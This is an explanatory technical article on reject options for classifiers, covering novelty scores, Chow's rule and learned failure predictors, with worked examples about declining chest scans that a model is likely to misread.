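# Combining novelty detection and meta-learning to reject inputs a model is likely to get wrong

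## When a model should decline to answer

A reject option lets a machine-learning system decline some inputs. Without one, a classifier must assign every input to a class it knows, so one that knows only lung diseases will label a photograph of a shoe as a lung disease. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most later work to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, which set out the theory of optimal rejection. Interest has revived as classifiers have moved into medicine, driving and other work where a wrong answer does harm. The declined input usually goes to a person. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, treat this as one way of dividing decisions between people and machines, in which an extra component assigns each case to one or the other to handle alone.

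Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to read chest scans. The classifier is the base model, whose answers may be accepted or rejected. A second component, the rejector, determines whether the base model answers or a radiologist reads the scan instead. If 1,000 scans arrive and the system answers 800 of them, 40 wrongly, its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) is 80% and its selective risk (the error rate on those inputs) is 5%. If the base model would have got 150 of the 200 declined scans right, those 150 are false rejections, which take up a radiologist's time unnecessarily. Without the rejector, the base model would have made 90 errors, so declining 200 scans reduces the error rate on answered scans from 9% to 5%. A stricter rejector would lower the error rate further but decline more scans. The risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage, is the usual way to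 show this tradeoff.

### Three hard scans

One morning the base model receives three scans that it will probably get wrong.

Suppose a chest X-ray is so blurred that what remains visible fits pneumonia and fluid on the lung about equally well, and no reader could tell which it is from the image. Declining to answer here is called ambiguity rejection. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines it as abstaining in regions where the model cannot recover the true relation between input and answer, and gives two causes that more training data will not fix. The input may not determine the answer, as with the blurred X-ray, or the model may belong to a family too simple for the task, such as a straight line where the real boundary curves.

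Another scan comes from a make of scanner that supplied none of the training images. Its contrast and grain differ from those of the training images, so the base model is extrapolating. Declining to answer because an input is too unlike the training data is called novelty rejection. Broken sensors, image tampering and slow drift in the incoming data can also produce such inputs.

The remaining scan looks ordinary and shows an old surgical scar. The hospital sees several of these a week, and the training set held plenty. The base model labels the scan harmless with a probability of 0.97, but according to the hospital's records, that label has been wrong on such scans six times in ten. Declining to label it is rejection by resemblance to past failures. Hendrickx and colleagues would class this as ambiguity, since the model departs from the true relation in a region where it had data. That's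 defensible, but in practice the usual test for ambiguity is low confidence, and the model's confidence here is high.

Each scan needs a different signal. The standard baseline for predicting failure is the maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives its top answer. Softmax, the last step in most neural classifiers, turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The maximum drops when two diagnoses fit the scan about equally well, so it catches the blurred scan. A novelty score, which rises as an input becomes less like the training data, catches the scan from the unfamiliar scanner. A failure predictor, a second model that learns from the base model's past errors to predict whether its answer is wrong, has the best chance of catching the scan with the scar.

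| Scan | Maximum softmax probability | Novelty score | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, fits two diagnoses | Low, so it catches the scan | Depends on whether the training set had blurred scans | Catches it if earlier blurred scans went wrong |
| Unfamiliar scanner | Often still high, so it can miss | High, so it catches the scan | Unreliable, with no past errors from this scanner |
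| Ordinary-looking scar | High, so it misses | Low, so it misses | Catches it |

These are tendencies, and much confusion comes from mistaking one signal for another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that some detectors wrongly equate a classifier's uncertainty with novelty, while others wrongly equate distance between internal features with novelty. They argue that larger models and more data don't fix this, because the detectors measure the wrong quantity.

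A method from Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguishes two of the cases but misses the scar. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each possible label a p-value. The p-value is low if the input would look strange next to earlier examples if that label were correct. The system keeps the labels whose p-values are above a chosen cut-off. In a two-label problem, it declines for ambiguity if it keeps both labels, declines for novelty if it keeps neither, and answers if it keeps exactly one. As an invented example, suppose the cut-off is 0.05. The blurred scan might get p-values of 0.40 and 0.35, so the system keeps both labels. The scan from the unfamiliar scanner might get 0.01 and 0.02, so it keeps neither. The scar might get 0.60 for "harmless" and 0.01 for "suspicious", so the system answers "harmless" and is probably wrong. The method guarantees an error rate only over the whole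 stream of inputs, and that guarantee can hold even if the base model is wrong on most scans in a small group.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Much of the research on runtime monitors, which check a model's answers while it is in use, has focused on telling the two apart. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, think this is the wrong target, and warn that very good novelty detection can give a false impression of safety. They would judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong answers, wherever the inputs come from. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard because classifiers are rarely perfect even on their own training data, so a model can get familiar inputs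 wrong too.

A case similar to the scar scan occurs in aviation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes camera images that look valid and produce a confident output, but don't activate the internal features the model's answer normally depends on. It proposes checking for those features inside the network and discarding the answer when they are missing.

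Whether a model can handle an unfamiliar input well depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers are still among those the base model can give, as with fog in a driving camera's images or scans from the hospital's new scanner. The base model may still be right on most of those scans, so a rejector that turns away everything unfamiliar will make many false rejections. Under semantic shift, some inputs have a right answer that the base model cannot give, as when a patient has a disease that the training labels left out. Any diagnosis the model returns for that patient is wrong, so declining is never a false rejection. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) therefore recommends scoring a rejector on whether the base model actually failed, as this is the only way to compare rejectors across every kind of shift.

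The terms vary from paper to paper. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses "semantic shift" for inputs from known categories with unfamiliar attributes, as when a pedestrian detector trained on summer images is shown people in winter coats. It uses "novelty" for inputs from a category outside the model's list.

### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, the system should decline to answer when the conditional risk of an input exceeds *c*, the loss assigned to declining. The conditional risk is the expected loss of the base model's answer on that input. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the conditional risk is the probability that the answer is wrong, 1 − *p*, where *p* is the true probability of the top answer. The system should therefore answer when *p* is above 1 − *c*.

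With *c* = 0.2, the model gives an answer with *p* = 0.9 because its expected loss is only 0.1, but sends a case with *p* = 0.55 to the radiologist because answering would have an expected loss of 0.45.

In a two-class problem, *c* has to be below 0.5, or guessing at random would have a lower expected loss than declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with the same cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. A rejector therefore needs to put inputs on the correct side of the threshold, which is a weaker requirement than getting every probability right.

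The rule is still hard to apply because *p* is the true probability and the base model supplies only an estimate. For the scar, the estimate is 0.97, which puts the conditional risk at 0.03, well under the threshold of 0.2, so the model answers. The record puts the risk at 0.6, so the model should have declined. Hendrickx and colleagues note that Chow's rule stops being appropriate when the confidence scores are themselves estimated from data, and that it is then better to set the threshold from the classifier's observed error rates. A failure predictor goes further and tries to learn the conditional risk itself from the record. That works where there is a record, but there is none for the unfamiliar scanner, which is the basic reason for wanting a novelty score as well. Using both scores raises the separate problem of how best to set thresholds on them.

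Many users can't assign a value to *c*. A hospital may find it easier to name the error rate it will tolerate, or the number of scans its radiologists can review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers both cases. In the bounded-improvement model, the user caps the selective risk and the system answers as many inputs as it can under that cap. In the bounded-coverage model, the user sets a minimum coverage and the system minimizes the selective risk.

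### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues sort rejectors by how they connect to the base model at the moment an input arrives.

A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the base model. In the hospital, it would compare each scan with the training images and pass on the ones that are close enough. It works with any base model, including one the hospital bought and whose internals it cannot access, and the base model doesn't have to run on rejected scans. But the rejector uses no information from the base model, so it typically handles novelty rejection.

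A dependent rejector runs after the base model and uses its output, most often by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. This suits ambiguity rejection, and an engineer can add it to a finished model. However, the rejector depends on the score being reliable, so it accepts the scar if the model's confidence is 0.97.

An integrated rejector is part of the base model. A single network has "decline" as an extra output and learns to predict and to decline together, so each task can adapt to the other. For instance, training can leave out examples the system will decline anyway, so that these outliers don't distort the predictor. However, changing the penalty for declining can mean retraining the whole model.

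A rejector can be trained together with a predictor and still be separate from it, though. *Generalized Learning with Rejection for Classification and Regression Problems* (2019) trains two networks simultaneously, one to predict and the other to reject the examples the first gets wrong. The rejecting network takes only the input. *Introspective Perception* (2016) had already argued for judging the input alone, because it may be feasible to predict that an image is difficult even when a vision system cannot get the right answer for it. So a separated rejector can also be trained on past failures to reject inputs the predictor is likely to get wrong.

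### Three meanings of "meta-learning"

In this field, "meta-learning" refers to three different activities, so a search for the term returns a mix of all three.

In one usage, the "meta" part is a failure predictor, a second model that learns from the first one's errors. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) run the base model on a held-out set of images and label each image 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then train a second network to predict this label from the image alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their base model gets 64.08% of the test images right. If it answers 80% of them, its accuracy can be at most 80.1%, which it reaches only if every rejected image is one it would get wrong. The paper reports 80.07% for MetaErr, which would make its ranking almost perfect, and 81.10% for MetaErr combined with the maximum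 softmax probability, which no ranking of the same images could reach. Something is wrong with the evaluation, so the paper is more useful for learning how to build a failure predictor than for judging how well one works.

Most machine-learning researchers use "meta-learning" to mean "learning to learn". *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes it as improving the learning algorithm itself over many learning episodes. In meta-training for rejection, each episode simulates a change in the data. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a failure predictor this way. Each episode uses a practice training set and a practice test set that deliberately differ, and the predictor is optimized so that what it learns from the first carries over to the second. Novelty detectors can be trained in the same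 way. In *Meta-learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space* (2022), each episode randomly selects some classes to serve as familiar data and others to serve as unfamiliar data.

The third usage is about choosing a detector. Dozens of novelty scores exist, none is best on every dataset, and a hospital with no labelled examples of "unfamiliar" scans has no direct way to compare them. *MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how eleven detectors performed on earlier datasets and fits a regression that predicts a detector's performance on a new one. The regression's inputs are vectors that a language model produces from short written descriptions of the dataset and the detector. On 24 test pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, the method had a better average rank than the eleven other selection methods it was compared with. *M3OOD* (2025) extends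 the approach to detectors for multimodal data. This approach picks one detector for a whole dataset before deployment and doesn't decide whether to reject any individual scan. It also assumes that the new data resemble at least one of the earlier datasets.

Methods that combine a novelty score with a learned failure predictor have no founding paper or standard version. They draw on work on the reject option, confidence estimation, out-of-distribution detection and runtime monitoring, and these fields don't share a vocabulary. Qu and colleagues call the failure predictor a confidence estimator, Totakura and Chakraborty call it a meta-model, and others call it a meta-classifier or an assessor.

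## Scoring how unlike the training data an input is

Most novelty scores need only examples of familiar data. A hospital can therefore use one on the day a new scanner arrives, before anyone knows how often the base model is wrong on the new scans.

The procedure is much the same for all of them. An engineer runs the training images through a neural network, often the base model itself, and records each image's features, which are the numbers that one of the network's inner layers produces for it. Features usually work better than raw pixels because two scans of the same chest can differ at nearly every pixel if the patient shifts slightly, while the later layers respond mostly to the shapes that matter for the diagnosis. The engineer then describes where the training features lie, for example with an average and a spread, or by keeping the full list. The network computes the features of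 each new scan, and the novelty score measures how badly they fit that description. The rejector declines the scan if the score is above a threshold.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores on familiar data. The user picks α, the share of familiar inputs they are willing to flag, sorts the *n* familiar scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position *n*(1 − α). With 1,000 familiar scans and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th score. Scans held out of training are safer to use, because a network often fits its training images more tightly than new ones.

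This fixes the share of familiar scans that the rejector declines at about 5%. The share of unfamiliar scans it catches still depends on how far those scans are from the training data. The rejector also declines some familiar scans unnecessarily. Suppose the base model gets 91% of familiar scans right and its errors on them are unrelated to novelty. Then the rejector declines about 50 of every 1,000 familiar scans, and the model would have gotten about 45 of those right.

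### Distances between features

The nearest-neighbour score keeps the features of every training example and measures how far a new input is from them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first scales each feature vector to length one:

*z* = φ(*x*) / ‖φ(*x*)‖

Here φ(*x*) is the feature vector of input *x*. The novelty score is the distance to the *k*-th closest training vector, *z*₍ₖ₎:

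*s*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

Suppose *k* = 3 and the closest training scans are at distances of 0.10, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.47. The score is the third distance, 0.45. With *k* = 1, the score would be 0.10, and a single odd training scan would make the input look familiar. Some papers, including *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), negate the distance so that a higher score means a more familiar input.

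The 2025 paper on latent spaces still used this method, citing its strong results across many datasets. It got similar results with a quite different measure of how far apart two sets of features are.

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored list with a summary. It uses the mean μ of the familiar features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

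*s*(*x*) = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

In this formula, *z* is the feature vector, with or without scaling. The formula measures distance in units of the familiar data's spread.

Suppose each scan has two uncorrelated features with a mean of 0. The first reflects image contrast and has a standard deviation of 1. The second reflects the patient's size and has a standard deviation of 3. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the mean in straight-line distance. But the variances are 1 and 9, so the first point scores √(9/1) = 3 and the second scores √(9/9) = 1. A value of 3 is rare for contrast but ordinary for size, which varies more. If the features of familiar scans follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of those scans score below about 2.45. A rejector with that threshold would decline (3, 0) and accept (0, 3).

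A classifier's features tend to form a separate cluster for each class, so the usual version keeps a mean for each class and scores an input by its distance to the closest one. This score can still be misleading if one class forms two clusters, such as scans of patients standing up and lying down. The mean then falls between the clusters, and an input near it scores close to zero even though no training scan resembles that input. The nearest-neighbour score would flag the input, but it requires storing every training vector and searching through them each time.

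### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. Training on familiar data makes it good at rebuilding familiar inputs, so a poor copy suggests a novel one. The novelty score is the average squared difference between the *d* pixels of the input and those of the copy, *x̂*:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*d*) Σᵢ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on 30,000 images of handwritten digits and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of its training errors. In a small test it accepted all 100 digits and flagged all 100 letters, which matched an earlier result from another group. When they repeated the experiment with the digits 2, 3 and 5 left out of training, the new autoencoder failed to flag 83% of the images of those digits. Apparently,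 a network that has learned to redraw the strokes of a 0, an 8 and a 9 can also redraw a 3 well enough to keep its error below the threshold.

An ordinary digit classifier had the opposite weakness. When it rejected images with a top probability below 0.99, it caught 86 of the 100 unseen digits but only 31 of the 100 letters. So a classifier can be most confident on the inputs that look strangest to a person, or that an autoencoder scores as most unlike the training data.

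Rausch and colleagues first narrowed the autoencoder's middle layer to seven neurons, one for each known digit, and resized the layers around it. This cut the share of unseen digits it missed to 8%. They chose the layout by experimenting on this same task, so 8% may be optimistic. They then changed the score so that the classifier labels both the original image and the autoencoder's copy, and the system flags the image if the two labels differ. This caught every unseen digit and every letter, but it also flagged 20 of the 100 familiar digits. At that rate, a hospital would send a fifth of its routine scans to a radiologist. Rausch and colleagues defend accepting these false alarms by arguing that a missed novelty is more dangerous.

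### Recorded ranges of neuron activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes the familiar data by the range of values each neuron takes. For every training example that the base model classifies correctly, the monitor keeps the neuron values at a chosen layer. It sorts them by class, splits each class into clusters, and draws the tightest box around each cluster, which consists of the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that cluster.

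In their small example, a layer has two neurons, and the training inputs of one class give the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box therefore runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. When the model predicts a class for a new input, the monitor accepts the prediction only if the neuron values fall inside one of that class's boxes. For this class, it would accept a prediction with values (0.02, 0.35) but reject one with (0.02, 0.45).

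The output is yes or no, but it is easy to turn into a score by measuring how much a box would have to grow to contain the point. On handwritten digits with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed all the false alarms.

The box monitor checked 10,000 handwritten digits in about two seconds on a laptop, and its memory use doesn't grow with the amount of training data. Tighter shapes with diagonal edges took 121 seconds, and they did worse monitoring one layer than boxes did monitoring four. But a box ignores which combinations of neuron values occurred in training. The box above contains the point (0.04, 0.39), although no training input had the highest value on both neurons at once. The monitor accepts a novel input that falls in such an empty corner, so Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another detector in parallel to catch it.

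The boxes also need enough data to grow large enough. When the monitor learned from the test images of the known classes as well, the false alarms disappeared and detection barely changed, so the alarms came from boxes that were still too small. On German traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the monitor needed coarser clusters and boxes enlarged by 10%.

### Training on known outliers

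All four scores require only familiar data for training. If an engineer can also collect unfamiliar examples, it is simpler to train the base model to recognize them.

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, add one extra class to a classifier that has *K* classes and give every outlier in the training set the label *K* + 1. The training loss is the usual one with a second term for the outliers:

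*L* = average of −log *p*(correct class) over familiar data + average of −log *p*(*K* + 1) over outliers

After training, the novelty score is the probability the network assigns to class *K* + 1, and the system declines any input whose score reaches the threshold. Because the network itself produces the score, the rejector is integrated, so a hospital that bought its base model from a supplier couldn't add it.

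Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether an extra class for outliers would work. Earlier researchers had doubted it because outliers can lie anywhere in the feature space, while a single class tends to cover one region. The team trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and used 100,000 unlabelled photographs from another collection as outliers. They tested on kinds of image that appeared in neither. With the threshold set to catch 95% of a set of scene photographs, the system wrongly flagged 7% of familiar images, against 43% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same network design. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 41% and 58%. The gain is large, although the comparison favours the extra class because it had 100,000 more images to learn from.

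The gap between 7% and 41% matters as much as the gain. Both figures come from the same method and the same collection of outliers, and only the test images differ. The same effect is stronger with text. A classifier that judges whether film-review sentences are positive or negative used Wikipedia text as its outliers. To catch 95% of a set of image captions, it had to flag 71% of familiar sentences. An older method, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given an outlier, flagged 33%.

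In effect, the network learns how much more probable an input is under the outlier collection than under the training data. An ideal novelty score would compute that ratio with the outliers the model will actually receive instead of the collection. The method therefore assumes that future outliers will fall on the same side of the boundary as the collected ones, and nothing guarantees this. If the hospital's collection were photographs of shoes and streets, the model would learn to decline those. A scan from the new scanner looks much more like a chest scan than like these photographs, so the model could easily treat it as familiar.

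### A bug finder that declines unfamiliar code

A novelty score alone can be a poor basis for deciding which answers to withhold. *Active Learning of Discriminative Subgraph Patterns for API Misuse Detection* (Kang and Lo, 2022) presents ALP, a research tool that looks for Java code that misuses an API, the set of functions through which a program uses a library. Older tools flag any code that departs from the common pattern, and they raise many false alarms because plenty of unusual code is correct.

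For each API, a person labels around 50 examples as correct or as misuse. ALP then finds fragments of program structure that are more common under one label than the other, about six per API on average, and records which of these fragments each new piece of code contains. An ordinary classifier uses this record to label the code "correct" or "misuse". A separate novelty detector can override the classifier, in which case ALP abstains.

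The detector is the Local Outlier Factor, which is related to the nearest-neighbour score. It compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are, so a point near a tight cluster scores as more unusual than one at the same distance from a loose cluster. Kang and Lo chose it because they expected most code to follow one dominant pattern, with smaller and looser groups around it. For example, if the labelled examples for an encryption library cover only DES and AES, code that uses RSA matches none of the fragments learned for either. The classifier has no basis for labelling that code, but the detector can flag it as novel.

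Kang and Lo tested ALP on 500 uses of APIs from 16 open-source projects, of which human annotators had judged 115 to be misuses.

| | Misuses reported | Of these, real | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the novelty detector | 200 | 72 | 36.0% | 62.6% |
| With the novelty detector | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 54.8% |

Precision is the share of ALP's reports that are real misuses, and recall is the share of real misuses that ALP reports. The detector removed 59 reports on unfamiliar code, and 50 of them (85%) were false alarms. Only 55% of the remaining reports were false alarms, so unfamiliarity was a useful warning sign here. But most of ALP's false alarms, 78 of 128, were on code that looked familiar, so the detector did not remove them.

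### Why novelty is not failure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review for safety engineers, gives the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the range of signs that a car built for Europe is meant to read. A rare European sign is inside that range, but the training set may hold too few pictures of it. The model may also fail to learn some other sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A novelty score should catch the Chinese sign and has a fair chance of catching the rare one. It is not especially likely to catch the sign that the model failed to learn, since pictures of it may be common in the training data. The review counts such a sign as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, but a detector that measures distance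 from the training data can still miss it.

The opposite mistake is to decline a novel input that the base model would have got right. This mistake can raise a detector's score on standard benchmarks. In the film-review experiment, Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested on longer film reviews from another website and on restaurant reviews. Their detector separated both from the familiar sentences almost perfectly, which counts as a success on the benchmark. But the classifier may still be able to tell whether a restaurant review is positive or negative, and every review it would have judged correctly is a false rejection.

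Guérin and colleagues measured both mistakes. They used three collections of small images as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained classes outside the model's list (semantic shift), three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar images (covariate shift), and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the model fail. This gave 27 datasets, and testing two network designs on each gave 54 scenarios.

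They first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which declines every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They could do this because they knew where each image came from. They then counted how many of the base model's errors the detector stopped. Under semantic shift, where every answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong by definition, the median share of errors stopped was below 93%. In most of these scenarios, more than 7% of the errors were on familiar images, so the detector accepted them. Under covariate shift and adversarial attack, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also declined many images that the model had classified correctly. Their warning about a false impression of safety is based on these results, since a real novelty detector can't do better than the simulated one.

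The 7% could be much worse in practice, because it depends on how many unfamiliar inputs arrive. A base model that gets 5% of familiar images and every unfamiliar image wrong would make 50 errors on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 errors on 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The perfect detector would stop 95% of those errors. If only 50 unfamiliar images arrived with the 1,000 familiar ones, the model would make 50 errors on each group, and the detector would stop half of them. A hospital that sees few unfamiliar scans is closer to the second case.

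It is also somewhat unclear what a perfect out-of-distribution detector would detect. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened CIFAR-10 images, the model's accuracy fell by about 13% but stayed above 80%. Whether those images count as out-of-distribution depends on the definition chosen, but that choice doesn't affect whether the model classified each one correctly.

They then compared six real monitors over the 54 scenarios: the Mahalanobis distance, Outside the Box, and four scores computed from the base model's outputs, including the maximum softmax probability. For each pair of monitors, they tested which was better at spotting unfamiliar images and which was better at spotting errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside the Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at spotting unfamiliar images. Someone who chose a monitor from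 published out-of-distribution scores could therefore pick the wrong one. They gave every monitor that needs a threshold the best possible one, so the comparison covers the scores themselves and does not show how well anyone could set those thresholds in use.

An easy improvement is to stop treating the base model's mistakes as examples of safe inputs. The CIFAR-10 model in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out while fitting a simple version of Outside the Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were correct. The gain is small, but it came from using only a little information about where the base model had gone wrong, and a failure predictor trains on that information directly.

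## Learning a failure predictor from past errors

To build a failure predictor, an engineer runs the base model on examples with known right answers and gives each one a correctness label, *r* = 1 if the model was right and *r* = 0 if it was wrong. A second model then learns to predict the label. Its output *g*(*x*) is the estimated probability that the base model's answer to input *x* is wrong, and the usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

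*L* = average of −[(1 − *r*) log *g*(*x*) + *r* log(1 − *g*(*x*))]

The loss is small when *g* is close to 1 on the base model's errors and close to 0 on its right answers. Many papers reverse the label and use 1 for an error.

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 labelled scans that were not used in training, and the base model gets 1,820 of them right, leaving 180 errors to learn from. If 20 of the scans show an old surgical scar and the model got 12 of those wrong, a good predictor should give the next such scan a score of about 0.6. Because *g*(*x*) estimates the conditional risk, the rejector can apply Chow's rule to it directly. With a penalty of 0.2 for declining, it declines the scar scan.

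How well this works depends a lot on what the second model sees.

### Judging the input alone

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) introduces ALERT, a predictor that uses only the raw input. ALERT is trained to predict a measure of accuracy suited to the base model. If the base model answers yes or no, the target is whether it was right, and ALERT is a support vector machine. The standard loss is max(0, 1 − *t f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is ALERT's score and *t* is +1 for an error and −1 for a right answer. If the base model labels every pixel of an image (segmentation), the target is the share of pixels it labelled correctly. ALERT is then a support vector regressor, whose standard loss counts only the part of each of ALERT's prediction errors beyond a small tolerance.

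ALERT describes each image with fourteen generic measures of colour, texture and layout. It flagged a ground robot's images when they had strong shadows or bad exposure. The robot could skip those frames and wait for a better one, without using any computation to segment them.

Zhang and colleagues explain why a second model might predict errors that the base model has not learned to avoid. A segmentation has so many possible outputs that knowing one is wrong reveals little about the right one. The second model may also use features that the base model lacks. The first reason is weaker when there are only two possible answers, since flipping an answer that is surely wrong gives the right one. But Zhang and colleagues expect ALERT mostly to find inputs on which the answer is unreliable, such as a greyscale photograph when the question is whether an object is red. The scar is another such input.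 If "harmless" and "suspicious" are the only labels, flipping the answer would be right only six times in ten.

Zhang and colleagues built ALERT for inputs that are familiar but difficult, and explicitly left unfamiliar ones aside.

### Reading the base model's outputs

The maximum softmax probability uses only one number from the base model's output. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) instead gives a small neural network the several highest class scores, sorted from highest to lowest. This input shows how the scores fall off but not which classes they belong to. The method also runs the base model on five altered copies of the image (flipped, blurred, turned grey, with higher contrast, and with a changed brightness curve) and adds those scores to the input. Wrong predictions should be more likely than correct ones to change under these alterations.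 The training loss is the cross-entropy above, with extra weight on errors.

They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Base model's task | Maximum softmax probability | Learned from the sorted scores | With the altered copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
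| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.864 |

On STL-10, most of the gain came from the altered copies. Learning from the base model's ordinary output added little, probably because the top probability already contains most of that output's information about errors. The copies provide new information, but they require running the base model six times on every input.

### Internal features and the True Class Probability

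In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) changed the training target to the True Class Probability (TCP), which is the probability that the base model gives to the right answer, whether or not that is its top answer. The scar scan has a maximum softmax probability of 0.97, but if the right label is "suspicious", its TCP is 0.03.

As *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) sets out, the TCP comes with two guarantees for a classifier with *K* classes:

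- If the TCP is above 1/2, the answer is right. The other classes share less than 1/2, so none of them can be on top.
- If the TCP is below 1/*K*, the answer is wrong. The probabilities add up to one, so some other class must have more than 1/*K*.

When the TCP is between the two limits, the prediction can be right or wrong. With ten classes and a TCP of 0.3, the prediction is right if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.7 evenly, and wrong if one of them takes 0.6. With two classes there is no gap, since both limits are 1/2.

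Nobody can compute the TCP of a new input, because doing so requires the right answer. Corbière and colleagues therefore train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate it from the base model's internal features. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a follow-up, describes it as a few fully connected layers whose last step keeps the output between 0 and 1. Making the network deeper did not improve it. A natural loss is the squared error between the estimate *ĉ*(*x*) and the TCP:

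*L* = average of (*ĉ*(*x*) − TCP(*x*))²

The paper on Dirichlet networks adds constraints at the boundaries and reports that this version predicted failures best. The system rejects an input when *ĉ*(*x*) is low.

The TCP also gives the second network more to learn from. Two correct predictions with TCPs of 0.55 and 0.99 have the same correctness label, but their TCPs show that the first was nearly an error.

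*Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) trains a small failure predictor on the internal features of a depth model, which estimates how far away the surfaces in an image are. The depth model is left unchanged. The predictor's AUROC is 0.863. If the system answers only the 70% of inputs that the predictor rates safest, the failure rate drops from 35.0% to 18.7%. Of every 1,000 inputs, it would decline 300, including about 219 that would have been failures and 81 false rejections. The paper points out that the predictor can show when to distrust a depth estimate but can't supply the correct one.

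However, access to internal features does not guarantee a better score. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that novelty scores computed from features, including the Mahalanobis family, consistently do worse than the maximum softmax probability at predicting failure. It argues that this is because most of these scores measure how well the features separate the classes, and the classifier's last layer has already used that separation to produce its probabilities.

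### Checking what the answer was based on

Some confident errors happen because the base model relied on the wrong part of the image. *Towards a Safer and More Reliable Selective Classifier*, a master's thesis by Chen (2022), introduces SceneRejector to catch these errors. The base model classifies photographs by room type. Earlier researchers had deliberately biased its training set by removing photographs with certain objects from some classes, so that the model would learn misleading associations. In two cases, the model mistook a kitchen for a dining room, with confidences of 0.79 and 0.83, because it had relied on objects such as tables and chairs.

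To train SceneRejector, Chen made a list of relevant objects for each type of room, using crowd workers' ratings and a measure of which objects are distinctive for that room. A bathroom's list includes a sink, a shower and a toilet. For each photograph, a saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced the answer, and an object detector identifies the objects there. A decision tree learns to predict the correctness label from whether each listed object was detected there.

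Chen also tried giving the tree the photograph's true room type as an input. The tree then rejected every photograph of the room types that the base model got wrong more often than right in the training sample. It had learned which room types were hard without using the objects, so Chen left the room type out.

SceneRejector caught confident errors, many with a confidence above 0.8. However, in the eight cases Chen reports in detail, between 14% and 46% of the answers it rejected were right. Adding it to a confidence threshold mostly gave no benefit. Chen attributes this to a simplification in the experiment, which replaced the choice among room types with a separate yes-or-no question for each type. As a result, many of the planted errors no longer counted as errors, and the base model's confidence became fairly accurate. The idea may work better on a model with less reliable confidence,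 but the few hundred photographs in the thesis are too few to establish that.

The correctness labels also don't reflect how the base model reached its answer. If it recognizes a kitchen only because it relied on a chair, the answer is still labeled 1, so the tree learns to accept it. Chen suggests having people check the labels for such cases.

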